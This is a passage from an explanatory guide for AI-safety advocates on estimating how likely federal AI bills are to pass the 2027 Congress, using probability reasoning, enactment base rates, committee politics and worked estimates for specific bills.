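If an advocate asks a member to endorse the proposal and the member doesn't, that is evidence too. On the same figures, 86 of the 100 members would decline, and 10 of those 86 would be committed, so a refusal lowers the estimated chance that a member is committed from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

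The most common arithmetic mistake is to count each friendly meeting as new evidence. Counting ten warm meetings separately would raise the estimate from 20 to 58 percent. But an office that was polite in March will be polite in June for the same reason, so the later meetings add very little unless something changes, such as the legislative director attending or the office asking for bill text.

The same act can be stronger evidence of commitment from one office than from another. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. They made up about half the caucus, and criticising a Republican Speaker before an election carried little risk for any of them. If 60 percent of committed Democrats would sign such a letter and 45 percent of the others would too, a signature raises the estimated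 chance that a member is committed from 20 percent to only 25 percent.

A letter from the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) a week later had fewer signatories, but an advocate can probably learn more from it about the Republicans who signed. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, joined the Democrat Tom Suozzi and the caucus's AI working group in urging Trump to coordinate with China on AI testing and incident reporting. A Republican takes some risk by asking a president of his own party to cooperate with China. But the request was for the administration to act, so the letter is weaker evidence of how Fitzpatrick would vote on a bill.

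Advocates who keep records can gradually replace these guesses with counts. After a year or two, an organisation could check how many of the offices that sponsored its bill had earlier signed a letter, and compare that with the number among offices that did nothing. The briefing campaigns' conversion rates can't give both numbers because they cover only the offices that agreed to a meeting.

### Finding the stage that blocks the bill

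A committed office is useful only if it can affect the stage where the bill is stuck. A bill's chance of becoming law is the product of its chances at each stage, where each chance assumes that the bill has survived the stages before it. Take a Senate bill with these invented figures:

| Stage | Chance, if the bill gets that far |
| --- | --- |
| The committee reports it | 0.5 |
| Leaders give it floor time | 0.4 |
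| The Senate passes it | 0.5 |
| The House passes the same text | 0.5 |
| The president signs it | 0.4 |
| All five | 0.02 |

No single stage looks hopeless, yet the bill has a 2 percent chance.

Suppose an advocate spends three months winning over one more sympathetic senator, which raises the chance of Senate passage from 50 to 52 percent and the bill's overall chance from 2 to 2.08 percent. If the advocate had instead spent those months persuading a reluctant committee chair, and raised the chance of getting through committee from 50 to 75 percent, the overall chance would have risen to 3 percent. Sympathetic offices are the most pleasant to visit, so advocates can easily spend most of their time on people whose support barely changes the outcome.

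A bill's chance of becoming law also can't be higher than its chance of getting through its weakest stage. If there is only a 5 percent chance that the president would sign it, and Congress could not override a veto, its overall chance is at most 5 percent, however well it does in committee.

This method gives too pessimistic an estimate if you forget that each chance depends on the earlier stages. A bill that has won 60 votes in a closely divided Senate must have support from both parties, so a president is more likely to sign it than the version that first went to committee. The chances also rise and fall together. If a serious incident raised all five to 70 percent, the overall chance would rise from 2 to 17 percent. A policy window matters so much because it can raise every chance at once, while a meeting usually raises one slightly.

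### How often bills become law

Actual enactment rates provide a check on these estimates. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 365 completed measures out of 17,823 introduced in the 2021–2022 Congress, or 2.0 percent, and 275 out of 19,315 in the 2023–2024 Congress, or 1.4 percent. The figures are unofficial, and the totals appear to include resolutions as well as bills. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) called the 2023–2024 Congress by far the least productive since at least the 1980s. Each party controlled one chamber during that Congress.

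The share of bills enacted is misleadingly low when measured partway through a Congress. By late March 2024, Congress had enacted 42 of the 11,877 bills introduced since January 2023, or 0.4 percent, according to data that the software company Quorum compiled for PolitiFact. Many of the bills that eventually passed did so in the final months of that Congress.

A serious AI bill could do better or worse than these averages. In Quorum's *115th Congress On Pace to Enact Most Bills Since 2008* (2018), about 4 percent of bills with cosponsors from both parties became law, though that was a productive period in a different political climate. But many bills that pass are minor, such as those naming post offices, and face none of the opposition that a frontier AI bill does. The averages also miss measures that become law inside another bill, as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act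 of 2020 did.

*Number of CRA bills by stage in the legislative process* (Hay and Perez, 2025) tracks 461 resolutions to overturn federal regulations, an unusual kind of measure, that were introduced between 1996 and 2024. Only 70 got a vote in either chamber, and 61 of those passed. Thirty-eight of the 61 got a vote in the second chamber, and 37 passed. Presidents signed 20 and vetoed 17.

Nearly every resolution that got a vote passed, so the main obstacle was getting one. That is probably true of most bills, because leaders avoid scheduling votes they expect to lose. The Senate figures don't apply to AI, since opponents can't filibuster these resolutions. But the vetoes are a useful warning for 2027, because they blocked almost half of the resolutions that had passed both chambers.

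### Push now, prepare or oppose

An advocate with a realistic estimate still has to decide when to act. The main reason to push early is that the opening may not last. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the candidates for Senate leader that their party had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. New majorities also fill their agendas quickly, and if a bill isn't ready in the spring, budget fights and campaigning may have taken the floor time.

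Representative Don Beyer argues that "we can't afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before adopting safeguards. If he is right, a modest reporting law in 2027 could be more useful than an excellent law in 2030, because officials would learn of warning signs while companies were building much more capable systems.

The case for waiting is strongest when the bill being considered would be hard to improve later, for instance because it permanently displaces state laws or lets Congress consider the matter settled. Waiting until Trump leaves office in January 2029 could allow a stronger bill, but nobody knows who will succeed him or which party will then control Congress.

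An invented example shows how lock-in can reverse a decision. Suppose a strong law is worth 100 points and a weak one 30. Without the weak law, Congress has a 25 percent chance of passing the strong one by 2030, worth 25 points. Passing the weak law cuts that chance to 10 percent, so the weak law is worth 37 points (a 90 percent chance of 30 and a 10 percent chance of 100). That is more than 25, so an advocate should support it. But if the weak law also cancels state protections worth 15 points, its value falls to 23.5 points, and the advocate should oppose it or press for changes. The chance that the weak law passes affects how much effort to spend, but not which side to take.

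Preparing means having a text that somebody could use at short notice. The most useful package combines language that Legislative Counsel has reviewed, a sponsor from each party on the right committee, an agency that has agreed it could do the work, and a short version that would fit in the defense bill. Early defeats can also help. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes state legislators returning with more targeted bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones.

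Opposing a bill is usually easier than passing one, because opponents only have to stop it at one stage. But they must act quickly when leaders attach a measure to a must-pass bill. A press release from The Tech Oversight Project (2025) cites a report of 17 November 2025 on House Republican leaders' plan to block state AI laws through the defense bill. By 26 November, Matsui and her colleagues had written to both parties' leaders in both chambers to oppose the plan. An organisation that needed a month to decide its position would have missed that debate.

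### The Congress that opens on 3 January

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats counting two independents. In the House, they can pass a bill without Republican support even if about 40 Democrats vote against it. In the Senate, they need all 56 of their votes and four Republicans to end debate.

Overriding a veto is much harder. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). A campaign threat is weak evidence of what he would do with any one bill, but this one fits his record on AI.

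The terms of the bill may matter more than the threat. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes Trump's Executive Order 14409 as ruling out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, while including measures on national security risks. Trump would have to reverse that order to sign a licensing bill, but he could sign a bill on incident reporting without doing so. Bernie Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that he thinks Trump is open to persuasion because "he changes his mind every day". That could help sponsors, but it also means that a promise from Trump may not hold a few months later.

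#### Disputes over who handles AI

Democrats haven't agreed on which committee should write an AI bill. Hickenlooper wants a Senate select committee, and Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, asked to see the details, and Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, did not endorse the idea. Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen as their Senate leader on 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer hasn't taken a position on a new committee.

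Some incoming House committee chairs have lobbied against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The House will probably decide soon whether to create one, because decisions about such committees feed into the rules package it adopts in January (National Law Review, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026).

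Advocates should ask whether a new committee could send bills to the floor. If so, it could settle disputes that now involve several chairs. A committee that can only investigate would keep AI in the news, but the existing committees would still control the bills and could use its unfinished inquiry as a reason to delay.

If nothing changes, a few committee chairs will matter most. Maria Cantwell is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Zoe Lofgren is in line to chair the House Science Committee. She told FedScoop that AI is one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion, but that she expected it to be the hardest to legislate on because it has become more politicised (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

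Lofgren's position shows why advocates can't assume that chairs are allies. In a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats, she objects to overriding state AI laws while Congress does nothing, but she also defends the California governor's vetoes of some AI bills. So she may support a federal law but resist some of the requirements safety groups want in it.

#### What the new caucus can do

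On 19 November, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. They want to give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute, and they plan to endorse bipartisan bills and have developers, experts and officials brief members after serious incidents, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. A briefing within days of an incident could help, because members would hear from outside experts before the company's account became the accepted one.

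A caucus is a voluntary group and can't send a bill to the floor. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Moran brings the number of Republicans to eight, still 23 short of the number needed to override a veto in the House, even if all eight return and vote to override. Three of the eight are from Utah, where a Republican state legislator plans to revive his frontier AI bill, so a group working there could combine its state and federal requests.

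The members don't all want the same policies. Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari want to ban superintelligence, while Whitesides calls doing nothing or banning AI a "false choice". Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte both joined, though they haven't agreed on the FRONTIER Act's new terms. Membership is a fair sign that an office will take a briefing seriously, but it doesn't show that the member supports any particular bill.

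Another new ally is Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI laws and won a House seat in November. Crowell & Moring lists federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections among his plans. A first-term member rarely controls a bill's progress, but Wiener knows which clauses companies fought in California and what he gave up to get a law passed.

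#### An estimate for two bills

An advocate can use these facts to put rough numbers on both Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act, with its audits and emergency orders, and a hypothetical bill that would only require frontier developers to report serious incidents. The figures are personal judgements, and an informed reader could reasonably halve or raise several of them.

| Stage, by the end of 2028 | Rewritten FRONTIER Act | Incident reporting only |
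| --- | --- | --- |
| The House passes it | 80% | 90% |
| It gets through a Senate committee and receives floor time | 60% | 70% |
| The Senate passes it, with 60 votes to end debate | 30% | 60% |
| Both chambers agree on one text | 80% | 90% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides him | 30% | 50% |
| It becomes law | 3.5% | 17% |

For both bills, the hardest stages are the Senate vote and the president's signature. If the House were certain to pass the FRONTIER Act, the bill's chance of becoming law would rise only from 3.5 to 4.3 percent, so winning over another friendly House Democrat would change little.

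Winning over the four Republican senators needed to end debate is worth far more effort. Cruz, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Chuck Grassley have all worked on bills related to AI safety, but they want different things. Hawley would have the government test models, Kennedy would let the company control the off switch, and Cruz objected to giving a federal board too much power. A bill that wins the support of one could easily lose the support of another, or of Democrats.

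The narrow bill is about five times as likely to pass as the FRONTIER Act. Leaving aside any effect on later laws, it is the better goal for an advocate who thinks it would do at least a fifth as much good. Someone who believes that only audits or limits on development would reduce the danger may reasonably choose the FRONTIER Act despite its lower chance of passing.

Congress can also do useful work that doesn't need the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects Democrats' promises of technology investigations, and Lau and colleagues say the plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. An investigation could establish when each company learned of its models' break-ins and whom it told, which the drafters of a reporting rule need to know. But the same members have also promised to look into Nvidia,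 government surveillance and Google's dealings with schools, so an advocate should give a committee chair's staff a specific list of questions before other subjects fill the schedule.

### Events that should change the estimate

The best time to write down what would change the estimate is before the event, because people tend to interpret news in favour of what they hope. Several events in 2027 should be visible to anyone following Congress.

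| Event | Effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| The January rules package creates an AI committee that can send bills to the floor | Up slightly |
| Obernolte and other Republicans cosponsor Trahan's version | Up, mainly for Senate passage |
| The caucus endorses a specific bill, with its Republicans in support | Up slightly |
| Cantwell and Cruz publish a joint text | Up a lot |
| Four Republican senators commit to the same text | Up a lot |
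| The White House formally supports a bill, or threatens to veto it | Up or down a lot |
| The Senate Commerce Committee hasn't held a markup by the August recess | Down |
| A serious AI incident leads to no hearing or briefing within a month | Down |

A joint text from Cantwell and Cruz would deserve the most attention early in the year, because AP reported in December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas to include in a final bill. Suppose it kept the FRONTIER Act's main duties and raised the chance of clearing committee and reaching the floor from 60 to 85 percent, and the chance of Senate passage from 30 to 55 percent. The overall estimate would rise from 3.5 to about 9 percent. Trump's position would then be the main obstacle, and advocates should shift their effort to people he listens to.

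Inaction should lower the estimate gradually. The lack of a markup by February 2027 means little, since committees will still be hiring staff. The lack of one by August would matter more, because seven of the Congress's 24 months will have passed and most bills never reach markup.

### Common misreadings

Advocates most often mistake politeness for support when they haven't asked for anything. They can remedy this by ending the meeting with a request that an unwilling office would refuse, such as asking the member to call the committee chair by a certain date. A refusal is useful information, and if the office agrees, the advocate can check whether the member made the call.

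Advocates also treat a growing number of bills as progress. LegiScan counts 19,835 measures in the Congress now ending, more than in either of the previous two, but only 140 have been completed so far. Even if a rush of laws passes in December, the number of measures introduced is a poor guide to the number enacted. A dozen competing AI bills may mean that a dozen members each want credit for their own proposal. It would be a better sign if several sponsors dropped their bills to support one text.

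A company that endorses "regulation", or even a named bill, may still oppose the terms that matter. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* quotes Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, as saying in September that OpenAI was claiming to have supported bills it had lobbied against. Bores has reason to be angry, since Leading the Future, the super PAC network whose donors include OpenAI's president, had spent more than $8 million against him in a congressional primary. But anyone can test his complaint by asking the company which clauses it accepts, which amendments its lobbyists are seeking, and whether it would still support the bill without preemption. If the company will answer only the first question, its endorsement is weak evidence of what it will do during a markup.

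One member's commitment to a bill doesn't show that a coalition is forming behind it. Ansari is clearly committed, and wrote in a post that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". The bill she helped introduce would stop work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill went to the House Oversight Committee and its Senate companion to Commerce. Both will expire in January. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had already described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation in June. An advocate who hears a call like Ansari's should ask the office which committee chair has agreed to a hearing and which Republican senator might vote for the bill.
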